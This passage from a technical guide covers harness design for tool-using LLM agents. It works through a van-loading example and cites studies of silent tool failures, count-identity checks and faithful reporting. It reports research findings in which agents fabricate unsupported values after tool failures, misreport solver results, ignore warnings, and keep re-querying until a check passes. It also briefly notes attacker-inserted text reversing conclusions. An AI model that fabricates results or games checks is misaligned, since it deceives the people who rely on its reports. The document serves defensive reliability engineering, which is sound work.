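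A non-specialist may find it easier to judge examples than rules. The harness can have the solver find a load that the formalization allows but that would violate a sentence in the request, then ask the dispatcher, "Could B and C go together?" The dispatcher can answer from knowledge of the pallets, without knowing the notation. If the model overlooked the sentence, it won't request that example, so the harness should also show loads chosen without the model's help. The faulty van formalization allows only eight non-empty loads, so the dispatcher could read them all. In a large problem, a few dozen random examples could easily miss a rule that matters only in rare combinations.

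Approval covers only the exact text that the person saw. The harness should store that text and run it, because the model may write a different problem if asked again. Only the numbers then need to change for the next day's pallets, and the stored version becomes the known correct formalization that the stricter checks require. If the model later proposes a change, the dispatcher can use ORSMT's first two questions to see examples of loads that the change would newly allow or forbid, and can approve it on that basis.

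## Catching tools that silently answer a different request

An approved problem statement still needs fresh data each day. Suppose the harness gets the pallets for van 7 from a warehouse catalog, which returns three entries per page and lists pallet C last. The harness reads only the first page and passes A, B and D to the solver. The solver returns A and D, worth 45, and correctly proves that no load chosen from those three pallets is worth more. B and C would have been worth 48, but the solver never received C.

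The checks described so far would all pass. Each entry has valid fields and plausible values, the capacity matches the fleet register, and the dispatcher approved the problem statement. A second run would return 45 again. This is a silent failure, a run that appears successful but answers a different or incomplete request without warning.

### How a tool can drop part of a request

Suppose the call asks for the pallets for van 7, with weights in kilograms. The warehouse also holds pallet E, which weighs 400 kg, is worth 30 and belongs on another van. The catalog could report success in each of these cases:

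| What the catalog does | What the solver receives | Load returned |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the whole request | A, B, C and D | B + C, worth 48 |
| Ignores the unit | The same pallets, with weights in pounds | D, worth 15 |
| Returns only one page | A, B and D | A + D, worth 45 |
| Drops the condition "for van 7" | A, B, C, D and E | A + E, worth 60 |

When a tool returns only some of the matching pallets, the solver may miss the best load, but the load it chooses will still fit in the van. Dropping a condition from the request is more dangerous because the tool then returns pallets that don't match, and the solver can put another customer's goods in the van.

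*SilentProbe* found a clear case in a commercial people-search service. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 records when the range was written as "51,200", the format the service expects. When it was written as "51-200", the service reported success but ignored the filter, returning 160,884 records, the same number as with no size filter.

Whether a tool silently answers a different request depends largely on where its rules appear. *SilentProbe* sent slightly wrong arguments to services from 27 vendors and excluded from its comparison any argument that the service interpreted correctly. All 111 wrong arguments produced an error when the schema stated the rule in a form that a program can check, but 44 of 61 failed silently when the rule appeared only in a sentence of the description. The researchers reached the services through the platform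 of Monid, a company they are affiliated with, and Monid's validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached the vendor. Across 2,501 public interface descriptions, only 15.2% of parameters had any rule that a validator could check.

Some tools ignore arguments by design. HL7, which publishes a standard for exchanging health records, advises servers to ignore search parameters they don't recognize or support, partly because network software may add parameters that the client doesn't control. The response includes a link that shows which parameters the server used, so a harness can compare it with the original request. The harness can also ask for strict handling, where the server returns an error for any unknown parameter, but servers don't have to comply.

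### The ToolUniverse audit

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such failures in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases and software. They took a random sample of 63 biological databases and similar resources, then studied 15 closely because the documentation pointed to possible failures. A model compared each resource's website, manuals, release notes and bug reports to find suspected faults, and the researchers ran queries aimed at each one. Two of them then rechecked 198 test cases by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

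Of these, 52 arose in the API, the interface other programs use to request data from the resource. Another 25 arose in the wrapper, the ToolUniverse code that adapts an API for agents, and 11 arose in the resource itself or in the agent's reading of the result. The researchers could not determine where the remaining three arose. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 cases, followed by search, filtering or ranking problems, with 20.

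A tool can silently return less than an agent needs. A search of EMDB, an archive of more than 61,000 electron-microscopy records, could return at most 1,000 of them. The wrapper for a database of bacterial genomes omitted quality scores that the API had supplied, so an agent could not distinguish a good genome from a poor one. With a European register of clinical trials, the agent misjudged how complete its results were because they came in pages.

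The 91 failures make up 46% of the test cases, but this is not a general failure rate. Singh and colleagues aimed the test cases at suspected faults, so the percentage partly reflects how accurate their suspicions were, and they say the proportions are not representative. They also describe the 15 resources as "randomly-selected" in one passage, but choosing resources at random would not remove this bias. The audit is better evidence about where to look for failures, since most of the confirmed ones had already happened by the time the agent received the result.

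### How often agents notice

An agent might still notice that a result looks wrong. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* with six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 24 tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Most of the 1,920 trials included one planted fault. Another model then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

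| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Tool no longer available | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% |
| Plausible but wrong value | 58.8% |
| None | 26.8% |

The first three faults produce an error message. In the fourth, the call succeeds, but the harness changes a number by 20% to 60%, removes an item from a list or replaces a field. The 58.8% figure overstates how well agents spot such errors, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked correctly. However, an agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it was counted as missing it.

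Reasoning models treated faulty results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models from the same developers. They were more likely to change their next action after a fault, but no more likely to recover from it. In a separate test, prompting two Claude models to check every result made no clear difference.

Newer models may read results more carefully than these old ones, but careful reading can't help when the result contains no sign of the fault. A list of three valid pallets looks the same whether the van has three pallets or four, so the agent or the harness has to get more information.

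### Checking a count without knowing the answer

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) describe SilentGuard, a system that gets this information by sending extra queries. They first tested how 15 public research APIs respond to plausible mistakes. Ten ignored a wrongly named filter and returned the unfiltered count as a success. ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Six of the 14 APIs they could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested without an error, and three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo.

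Of the 15, 11 had at least one of these silent faults. The researchers made the mistakes deliberately, so this count doesn't show how often agents trigger the faults.

SilentGuard's main check is the count identity. Let *N* be the number of records that a query reports. For any conditions *R* and *C*,

*N*(*R* and *C*) + *N*(*R* and not *C*) = *N*(*R*).

Suppose the warehouse holds ten pallets, four of them for van 7. The harness asks how many pallets are for van 7, how many are not, and how many are in the warehouse. The first two answers must add up to the third.

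| What the catalog does | Van 7 | Not van 7 | All | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 4 | 6 | 10 | Passes |
| Ignores the van number | 10 | 10 | 10 | Fails |
| Never reports more than 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Fails |
| Ignores the word "not" | 4 | 4 | 10 | Fails, although 4 is right |
| Also matches van 70, which has one pallet | 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes, although 5 is wrong |

The harness repeats the check for each condition in the query, using two extra queries each time. It needs neither the right answer nor another call to a model. After each result, SilentGuard applies these rules:

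1. If every check passes, release the result to the model.
2. If a check fails, send the same call again, and release the new result if it passes.
3. If the second result also fails an exact check, such as the count identity, withhold the value.
4. If it fails only a check that might itself be wrong, release the result with a warning.

Some checks are rules that a program learns from fault-free results, such as "this field is always positive". SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate of such a check as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of fault-free examples that followed the rule. It withholds a value only if this estimate is at most 1%, which takes at least 98 examples.

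Withholding a count means deleting it from the response. If the model still answers with a count that has not passed the check, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, it reports that it cannot determine the count.

### Warning the model or withholding the value

Dip and colleagues compared these treatments on a catalog of 400 invented records. Each of the 36 tasks was to count the records that met two or three conditions. They planted six kinds of fault, including an ignored filter, a capped total and a count off by one. The fault repeated on every call, so retrying could not fix it.

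Seven open-weight models attempted every task twice under each fault. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, since replaced by GPT-6, took the same test. The table gives the percentage of faulty runs that ended in a wrong count.

| Treatment | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Model runs the check itself | 56.2 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
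| Harness warns the model | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Harness warns, and the model may abstain | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| Harness withholds the value | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The warning did almost nothing to stop the open models from reporting the number, even though their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Adding explicit permission to answer "cannot be determined" helped much more, but error rates ranged from 0% for one model to 59% for another. With the same permission but no check, 73.3% of answers were still wrong, because the models had no evidence of a problem.

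Another comparison separates the effect of the evidence from the effect of the power to block. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, reviewed each result with or without the answers to the harness's extra queries. When the judge saw those answers but could only advise, 71.2% of the agents' final answers were wrong. When the harness blocked whatever the judge flagged, but the judge had not seen the extra answers, 70.8% were wrong. With both the evidence and the blocking, 6.1% were wrong.

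The harness also has to hide any count that fails the check. In one version, it accepted only counts that passed but left the failed ones visible, and the open models gave 8.8% wrong answers and the three GPT-5.6 models gave 33.9%. In about half of the open models' wrong answers, the agent kept sending new queries until one passed, then reported its count. Some of these queries were valid but answered a different question.

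When the GPT-5.6 models ran the check themselves, they gave almost no wrong answers but became far too cautious. They correctly answered only 20.4% of fault-free tasks, compared with 92.1% without protection and 98.1% with SilentGuard. The open models scored 84.9% on fault-free tasks with or without SilentGuard.

If the harness only warns about a value, the model still decides whether to use it, whereas withholding the value leaves that decision to the harness. In these tests, switching from warning to withholding mattered more than the choice of model. Without protection, the most capable GPT-5.6 version did worse than the average open model. The GPT-5.6 tests ran on a private platform at Genentech, a biotechnology company, so other researchers can't check the counts against the logs. But the open models' results suggest the same conclusion, and the researchers can share most of those logs.

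### The answers lost to abstention

SilentGuard rarely recovers the right count. On the faulty runs, the open models' rate of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and 95.8% of runs ended without a count. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from the fault that ignores "not", which breaks the check's own queries but leaves the original count correct, as in the table of pallet counts.

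Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. Withholding then scores better on the faulty runs if

λ > (16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7) ≈ 0.19.

SilentGuard is therefore worth using even if a wrong answer does only a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. Agents also lose fewer answers when faults are less common. If a quarter of calls are faulty, Dip and colleagues calculate that unprotected agents would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% and get 3.3% of them wrong.

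The harness can also try to repair the count automatically by working out the same number through other queries. On the original faults, this gave 57.3% correct and 3.0% wrong. After finishing the system, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the harness on them without a model. Of 216 results, automatic repair got 79 right and 102 wrong, and it marked 49 of the wrong ones as verified. SilentGuard got 41 right and 53 wrong, and withheld the other 122. A builder should therefore use automatic repair only for faults whose repairs a check can confirm.

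On real APIs, much of the benefit came from a simpler check that compares each parameter name with the API's published list. The researchers gave agents documentation for nine public APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard cut the open models' wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised their correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. The name check alone did just as well, with 21.0% wrong. The rejection identified the wrong name and often listed the valid ones, so the agent could correct its query instead of giving up.

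### Faults that the checks cannot see

SilentGuard's 1.7% applies only to kinds of fault that the count identity can detect. On the six new kinds, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining ones came from faults that satisfied the identity, such as matching van 70 along with van 7. The full check caught only 2.8% of the wrong counts from an API built to give consistent false answers.

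The check also can't detect a condition that never reached the tool. In one *SilentProbe* test, models asked to find certified pre-owned cars searched for "used" ones in all 23 attempts, because the description listed only "used" and "new". The search worked correctly and returned plausible cars, but for a broader request than the user's. Only a comparison with the user's message could reveal the missing condition.

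Comparing parameter names doesn't catch values in the wrong format. The date filter of iNaturalist, a database of wildlife observations, ignores dates in the wrong format. When the documentation gave the wrong format, the parameter name was still valid, so the name check passed and every answer was wrong. SilentGuard also changes a filter's value and checks that the count changes with it. This reduced wrong answers to 20.0% but raised correct answers to only 2.9%, because the agents seldom found the right format.

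Even an exact check can raise a false alarm if its assumptions fail. Suppose one of the ten pallets has no van number. Many databases leave blank entries out of both "van 7" and "not van 7", so the catalog would return four pallets for the first, five for the second and ten in total, and the check would fail although four is correct. Adding a query for blank entries fixes this. The total can also change between queries if a truck delivers another pallet. The harness should query a fixed snapshot of the catalog if it can, or repeat all the queries before it withholds anything.

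### When a check should only warn

Some tools have no exact check. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) had a program learn rules from fault-free runs, such as which fields a tool always returns and which values are always positive. When a result breaks a rule, their monitor leaves the result in place and adds a notice that the agent may ignore.

In an early audit, these rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results. As with input checks that refuse correct values, even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. If 1% of all results are faulty, only about 37% of the flagged ones are, so a harness that withheld every flagged result would mostly discard good data. If 10% are faulty, the figure rises to 86%. A builder therefore needs to estimate how common faults are before letting such a check block results. In the van example,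 the rule "van 7 normally carries at least four pallets" should only produce a warning, because the van may really carry three on some days.

Warnings can help when the agent has something else to try. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested four models on 80 multi-step tasks with planted silent faults, and warnings raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%. The gain came from the warnings' list of other tools that could do the same job. Agents given warnings without the list did no better than agents given no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. Dip and colleagues similarly found that naming the recovery tools cut the open models' rate of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 37.2%.

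The notices can do harm even though agents can ignore them. On 114 fault-free pairs of runs, they accompanied five extra successes and five extra failures. They also depend on the faults resembling the learned rules. When Panthi and Abdelfattah planted faults from a published list of real incidents, the monitor detected about 46% of them. It caught 83% of errors in structured values but only 22% of those in ordinary text, and the notices did not improve the completion rate.

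*Outcome Monitors* doesn't compare warning with withholding, and Dip and colleagues found little difference between them with a fallible check. On 80 tasks, agents succeeded 33.5% of the time when the harness warned and 32.1% when it withheld. The case for only warning therefore depends mainly on the arithmetic of false alarms.

Agents may respond better to warnings about actions than to warnings about values. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a harness blocked calls that broke a procedural rule and explained why. Even for the type of rule they resisted most, agents repeated the blocked call in only about 4% of cases. But because the harness also blocked the calls, this doesn't show that advice alone would have worked.

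Retrying, another mild response, suits faults that soon clear. In one test where only the first call to a tool failed, sending every call twice gave a success rate of 60.4%, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But it also repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. A harness can safely retry a catalog search, but it should not retry a payment unless the tool guarantees that a second request has no further effect.

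### Finding pallet C

In the van example, the best outcome is for the catalog to report a total of four along with its three entries. The harness can then tell by an exact comparison that an entry is missing, so it shouldn't pass the list to the solver yet. It can request the next page, confirm that it now has four different pallets, and run the solver on all of them, which returns B and C, worth 48.

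Some tools report the number of results on the page as the total. The catalog would then report a total of three pallets and list three, so the comparison would pass. If the catalog caps every total at three, the count identity still reveals the fault, because three pallets for van 7 and three for other vans do not add up to the three reported for the warehouse.

If the catalog has lost its entry for C, it will report three pallets for van 7, six others and nine in all. The identity holds, and no further query to the catalog will reveal the omission. Dip and colleagues point out that a check on the returned records can remove one that doesn't belong but cannot reveal one that the API never returned. On new kinds of fault, SilentGuard cut the share of wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but it also cut the share of correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1%.

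A second record can show that a pallet is missing from the catalog. The order system is the authoritative source for each pallet's worth, and it lists C for van 7 with a worth of 24. The harness can compare the pallets listed in the two systems, find that C appears only in the order system, and hold the run until someone in the warehouse looks for it. If the van has to leave before then, the solver can still run on A, B and D. The harness should then label the result as the best load of those three pallets and tell the dispatcher that C is missing from the catalog.

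## Reporting the solver's result faithfully

Once the warehouse has found pallet C, the solver returns B and C, worth 48, and the model writes the answer for the dispatcher. The model may misstate the result, for example as 45. It may mix up several correct results if the dispatcher asked about more than one van. Or it may conclude that no better load exists when the solver stopped early. Most of the checks described so far run before the model writes this answer, so they can't catch such mistakes.

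### Comparing the conclusion with the verified result

Huang and Deng model the loop for yes-or-no questions. For the van, the question might be "Is B and C the best load?"

1. The language model turns the question into a formula, which here describes a load that fits and is worth more than 48.
2. The solver returns a verdict with a certificate. "Unsat" means that no such load exists, and "sat" means that one does.
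3. A separate checker tests the certificate. If it passes, the harness has a verified verdict *v*.
4. The language model writes an answer, which restates the verdict and draws a conclusion.

A fixed rule ρ gives the correct conclusion for each solver verdict *v*. Here ρ(unsat) is "yes, B and C is the best load" and ρ(sat) is "no". The answer is faithful if its conclusion equals ρ(*v*).

A harness could run three different comparisons on the answer. Suppose the verified verdict is "unsat".

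| What the model writes | Restated verdict matches *v*? | Conclusion matches restated verdict? | Conclusion matches ρ(*v*)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The solver found no better load, so B and C is the best." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The solver found no better load, but B and C is not the best." | Yes | No | No |
| "The solver found a better load, so B and C is not the best." | No | Yes | No |

Only the last comparison rejects both wrong answers. Huang and Deng prove that any check catching every wrong conclusion without rejecting correct ones must use both the conclusion and the verified verdict.

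To make that comparison, code must first compute ρ(*v*). Since ρ(*v*) is the correct conclusion, the code can print it instead. Printing is also easier than checking, because a program that checks ordinary prose must first find the conclusion in it. In Huang and Deng's experiments, the models answered in two fixed lines, so the conclusion was easy to find.

The guarantee still depends on a correct solver and a faithful formula, as described earlier, and also on a correct rule ρ. Huang and Deng excluded formulas on which the solver timed out, so a live system needs a third conclusion, "not determined". Finally, the solver's verdict must determine the answer. If it doesn't, as with "Should the van leave now or wait for pallet E?", code can neither check the conclusion nor print it.

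Narration errors were rare without interference. Four of the five small open models never reversed a conclusion, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 4 of 240 cases. Reversals became common when an attacker could add text to what the model read. Warnings in the prompt reduced them but did not eliminate them.

### A number with too many digits

Numbers are easier to misreport than a yes-or-no verdict. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 158 multiple-choice questions about PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. The wrong options typically differed from the right one only in the last digit.

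When the harness saved the simulator's report to a file instead of showing it, the GPT models often left it unopened and read a second file they had requested. This file gave the same results with more digits. For one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 truncated this to 2.750 instead of rounding it to 2.751. In cases where truncation led to a wrong option, GPT-5.2 chose that option 26 times out of 35, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so once in 35.

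The researchers reran all 11,007 simulator calls to find out whether each agent had computed the right value, seen it and used it. Once GPT-5.2 had seen the right value, it answered correctly about 95% of the time when the report was in view, but only 82% when it was in a file. Telling the agent to round correctly made no difference, but telling it to answer from the report raised the figure to 99%.

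Code can avoid the problem by doing the rounding itself, after any comparison that depends on the number. Two pallets of 500.3 kg each weigh 1,000.6 kg together, which is over the van's limit, but cutting off the last digit makes them appear to be within it.

### Values that no tool returned

If a tool fails, the model may have no correct value to restate. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 requests, each for a single fact, such as an account balance, that only one tool could supply. The harness forced the model to call the tool, which always returned something unusable. The main analysis covers the 688 requests for which the tool was described as returning the fact.

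Gemini 2.5 Flash misled the user in 14.1% of responses when instructed to base its answer on the tool's result. Nearly all of these stated a value that the result did not support. Some repeated unreadable content as if it were data, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!" About one response in 700 instead blamed a restriction that didn't exist.

Whether the result carried an error status mattered most. The model never misled the user when the result had `status: error`. With `status: ok` and no usable value, it misled the user in 3.5% to 45.3% of responses, depending on what the tool returned. The rate was highest when the word "[REDACTED]" replaced the value.

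*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 longer tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. The researchers planted nine types of fault, but each task had another route to the right answer. Over 2,100 runs, the agents answered correctly 45.6% of the time, admitted failure 37.1% of the time and asserted a wrong or unsupported value 17.3% of the time. The last figure ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

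Partial data caused the most trouble, with wrong values in 38.3% of runs. In one of these, a database returned only half its rows, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue, when the true figure was 48,750. Agents rarely repeated the faulty call because nothing suggested that it had gone wrong.

### Why the two studies give different rates

| | Single lookups | Multi-step tasks |
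|---|---|---|
| Right answer still possible? | No | Yes, by another route |
| What counts | Unsupported value or false excuse | Any wrong or unsupported value |
| Overall rate | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Explicit refusal or error | 0% | 16.0% |
| Worst unmarked fault | 45.3% (redacted value) | 38.3% (partial data) |

The overall rates are not directly comparable, although they look similar, because nearly half the runs in the multi-step tasks recovered and had no need to invent anything. Among the multi-step runs that did not reach the right answer, 17.3 / (17.3 + 37.1), or about 32%, asserted a wrong value, and this is the fairer figure to compare with 14.1%.

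The definitions explain some of this difference. Kaynar and colleagues count a total from an incomplete table as fabricated even if the agent correctly added up every row it received. In Sethi and colleagues' test, the truncated result stopped before the requested value, such as a balance, so the agent had nothing plausible to report, and only 3.5% of responses misled the user.

The 16.0% for explicit refusals comes from an experiment that varied only what the faulty call returned. When the call returned misleading partial data, the rate was 35.2%. After a refusal, an agent on a multi-step task could keep working and build a wrong answer from other sources, which was impossible in the single lookups. The rate also depends on which models are tested. After a refusal, DeepSeek-V4 never asserted a wrong value, while Llama 3.1 8B asserted one in 33% of runs, close to its 37% with partial data.

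Marking a failure helps in both settings, but it stops models from inventing values completely only in the simpler one. Neither study estimates how often live agents invent values, because the researchers planted a fault in every run they counted. If one lookup in a hundred failed, and 14.1% of those failures led to a misleading answer, about one answer in 700 would be misleading.

### Marking failures before the model writes

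Sethi and colleagues also added a prompt instruction that listed what counts as a failure and required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. This cut misleading responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. Asking the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, cut them only to 6.5%. Every tool result in the test was unusable, though, so the test couldn't measure how often the instruction makes a model reject good data.

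A prompt helps less when the data looks complete. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report missing data and never to invent a value. The share of runs with wrong values fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it did not fall in the runs with partial data. The problem also extends to corrupted data. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), 14 models adopted corrupted web search results 68% of the time, and their reasoning sometimes included doubts about a result or even the right answer.

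The harness should therefore mark every failure it can detect before the model sees the result. Sethi and colleagues propose this but did not test it. If a value fails an exact check, the harness should withhold it, since Dip and colleagues found that a warning alone left most answers wrong. In the van example, if the solver times out and the harness passes on `status: ok` with an empty list of pallets, the model could easily take this as advice to send the van empty. The harness should instead pass on `status: error` and the reason.

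Checking the answer afterward catches some of the remaining errors. Kaynar and colleagues used code to check whether the main values in an answer appeared in any tool's output and to recalculate simple totals. A stronger model also checked for known mistakes and for answers that addressed the wrong question. Together, these checks raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut wrong values to 10.8%. When the agent received only part of the data, wrong values fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total calculated from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. In an earlier version, a model simply judged whether an answer was invented, and it rejected almost as many correct answers as wrong ones.

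### Combining correct results

Suppose the dispatcher asks which of three vans could carry the most valuable load. Van 7 can take 1,000 kg, van 8 can take 1,100 kg and van 9 can take 900 kg. The solver correctly returns loads worth 48, 54 and 39. If the model skips van 8, it recommends van 7, whose load is worth 6 less. If it reports van 8's result as van 7's, the warehouse loads A and B into van 7 and overloads it by 100 kg.

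Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues at the University of Michigan and General Motors measured errors of this kind in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026). They gave an agent software tools that classify the condition of welding equipment from sensor readings, then asked it questions such as which of eight welds showed the most worn welding tool. They computed the right answers from the same software's outputs, so any wrong answer came from how the agent gathered or combined those outputs.

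Scores on six tasks ranged from 39% for GPT-4.1 to 100% for three Claude models. A separate audit covered 72 attempts, of which 15 failed. In ten of the failures, the agent never obtained a decisive reading. In four, it had the decisive reading but still named the wrong weld. In the last, it invented arguments for a tool that takes none, received error messages and answered anyway.

Much of the trouble came from the tools' design. An agent had to load a weld before requesting its readings, and the tools kept only the last weld loaded. The two GPT-4.1 models often loaded all eight in a row, so all the readings they then requested were for the eighth. The models then answered with the first weld on the list. When the researchers allowed only one tool call per turn, GPT-4.1 got all 60 attempts right, up from 25 of 60.

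A safer van tool would take the van's number in every call and return it with the result, so that a load can't be matched to the wrong van. Better still, code can run the solver for each van, confirm that it has one result for each and pick the largest. Ajenifujah and colleagues point out that a short script could answer all their questions exactly. The agent contributes by accepting requests in ordinary language, which it can still do if it calls the script.

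Even a single tool result can be hard for a model to process. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on extracting answers from structured tool results. Changing the processing method altered performance by 3% to 50%. Those models are now old, but code can extract a named field without this variation.

### A report that code fills in

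If the solver's result determines the answer, code should generate every part of the report that the dispatcher might act on, and the model should add only an explanation.

| Field | Source | Report for van 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Solver's solution | B and C |
| Weight | Warehouse scale and fleet register | 1,000 kg of 1,000 kg allowed |
| Worth | Order system | 48 order-system units |
| Solver status | Solver's status and gap | Best load: none that fits is worth more |
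| Remaining gap | Solver's bound and the load's worth | 0% |
| Assumptions | Provenance records and solver settings | One trip; enough floor space; pallets stay whole; no pallet has to travel |
| Explanation | Language model | "Pallet A has the highest worth per kilogram, but it leaves room only for D. B and C fill the van and are worth more together." |

A developer writes the sentence for each solver status in advance:

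| How the solver stopped | What code prints |
|---|---|
| Gap of zero | "Best load: none that fits is worth more." |
| Load found, gap above zero | "This load fits, but a better one may exist." |
| Proof that no load qualifies | "No load meets all the requirements." |
| Out of time with no load | "No answer yet. A suitable load may exist." |
| Error or failed check | "No result." |

The code should use both the solver's label and the gap to choose the sentence, because some optimizers label any result within the tolerance "optimal". With a tolerance of 10%, such an optimizer could label A and D "optimal". The report would then give the gap of 9.3% and add that no load can be worth more than 49.2.

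Some fields in the solver's result should not simply be copied into the report. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026) describes a program that reports on solved optimization problems. For the same problem, different solvers may return an error, a meaningless zero or conflicting figures for quantities such as the value of loosening a limit. The program therefore reports such a quantity only if both the problem's form and the solver support it, and otherwise marks it unavailable. In the van example, if pallets could be split, extra capacity would be worth 0.048 per kilogram, or 4.8 for 100 kg. With whole pallets, the first 99 kg add nothing and the hundredth adds 6. The field for the value of extra capacity should stay empty unless the harness runs the solver again at 1,100 kg.

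A looser design lets the model write numbers in its own sentences and has code check them. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes that the model tag each number with the record it came from. The program that displays the answer compares each tagged number with its record and marks the number as verified if they match. Since the program adds the mark, the model can't fake it. Numbers without a tag appear unmarked.

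This suits longer answers, but it protects less than the template. One of the proposed rules accepts a number if it rounds to the same figure as the recorded value. With rounding to whole numbers, a growth rate of 6.4% would pass when the recorded rate is 5.7%, because both round to 6%. A verified number can also appear in a false sentence. The model could write "A and D are worth 48" and tag the number with the record for B and C, and the number would still be marked as verified.

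The explanation in the template has a similar weakness. The harness can reject any explanation that contains a digit, but "there is room for A as well" would pass because it contains no digits. The report should therefore label the explanation as the model's own, and the warehouse should load from the fields above it.

### Questions that fixed fields cannot answer

Fixed fields show the dispatcher the best load, but the dispatcher may well then ask, "Why not pallet A?" If a model answers on its own, it may wrongly state that A cannot travel, or mention "various constraints" without naming any.

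Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, have the solver find the reasons first. For the van, their method would work like this:

1. Code turns the question into a constraint: A must travel.
2. It adds a second constraint: the load must be worth at least 48.
3. The solver finds that no load meets all the constraints.
4. It extracts a minimal conflict, a set of constraints that cannot all hold but would be satisfiable if any one were removed. Here these are the two new constraints and the weight limit.
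5. Code puts each constraint into words with a template and links those that involve the same pallets.
6. The model turns the linked reasons into a paragraph.

If the solver finds a load in step 3, the user's alternative is as good as the recommendation, and the report should state this. With a limit of 900 kg, for instance, the answer to "Why C and D, and not B and D?" is that the two are tied.

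In tests on degree planning and project scheduling, explanations built this way contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors than those from a model without the linked reasons. The reasons can still be incomplete. "Pallets stay whole" is a relevant reason here, because a load with a split pallet could include A and be worth more than 48. But if that rule is written as a property of the variables rather than as a constraint, the conflict won't include it, so a developer has to add it to the template.

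Experts must also write the question patterns and the wording for each application. Lera-Leri and colleagues list ten patterns for degree planning, such as why one subject appears in place of another. A question outside the list has to go to the model, which may translate it into the wrong constraint. Users would catch some of these mistakes if they saw the constraint in words before the solver ran.

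Other questions can't be translated for the solver. "Will A's customer mind waiting until tomorrow?" depends on facts and judgments that nobody gave it. A strict template would leave the question unanswered, even though the model might have read the customer's last three emails and have something useful to add. The model can summarize those emails in a separate, labeled section that links to them. If the dispatcher then decides that A has to go today, the harness adds that as a constraint, the solver runs again, and code prints a new report.

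## Testing whether the advice can change the result

The van system lists "pallet to try first" as a hint, but that label only records what the builder intended. To find out how the system uses the hint, the builder can change it while holding every binding input fixed, and check whether the accepted load changes. If it does, and nobody declared beforehand that it might, the hint has authority over the load.

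### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines this property exactly for computer security and calls it noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

Take a sequence of commands *w*, each labeled with the user who gave it. Let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after the system has carried out *w*, and let *P*(*w*) be the same sequence with group *G*'s commands deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with group *H* if

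out(*w*, *u*) = out(*P*(*w*), *u*)

for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*. A narrower version deletes only some of *G*'s commands, so *G* may still influence *H* through the rest.

In the van system, *G* is the model, its hints are the commands to delete, and *H* is the warehouse crew reading the loading sheet. If the model suggests starting from A and D, deleting that suggestion must leave the sheet unchanged. If every hint gives the same sheet as no hint, all hints give the same sheet, so a run without advice can serve as the reference for all the others.

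Goguen and Meseguer mostly discussed secrecy, such as keeping the actions of users with secret clearance invisible to everyone below them. Here, the concern is instead that bad information from an advisor gets in. One of their examples is close to this: a policy that lets only a designated security officer's commands change the table of permissions. Their definition also covers everything a user sees, whereas a hint may legitimately change the solving time or the explanation. Because the definition applies to every possible sequence of commands, showing that a system meets it calls for a proof, and a test checks only a sample of those sequences.

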